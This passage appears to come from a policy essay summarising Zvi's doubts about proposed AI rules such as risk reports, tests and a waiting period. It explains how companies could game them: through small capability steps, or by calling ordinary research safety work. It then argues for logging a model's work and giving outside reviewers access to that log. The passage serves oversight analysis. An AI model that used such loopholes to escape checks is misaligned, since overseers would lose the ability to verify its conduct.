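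Zvi also doubts that the proposed risk reports and tests would have "teeth", because a company that wanted to game them probably could. The waiting period has similar weaknesses. A company could improve its models in steps so small that no model was "significantly" more capable than the last, and never have to wait. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work, which would sometimes be partly true, because making a model more reliable often makes it more useful.

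A company can enforce the wait on its staff fairly easily by blocking the new model from the systems where they do capabilities research. Outsiders would have to check that the block was in place and that nobody had bypassed it, which would require seeing what the model was working on. But Zvi reports that laboratories haven't given their embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law would therefore have to require a log of each new model's work during the wait and give someone outside the company the right to read it.
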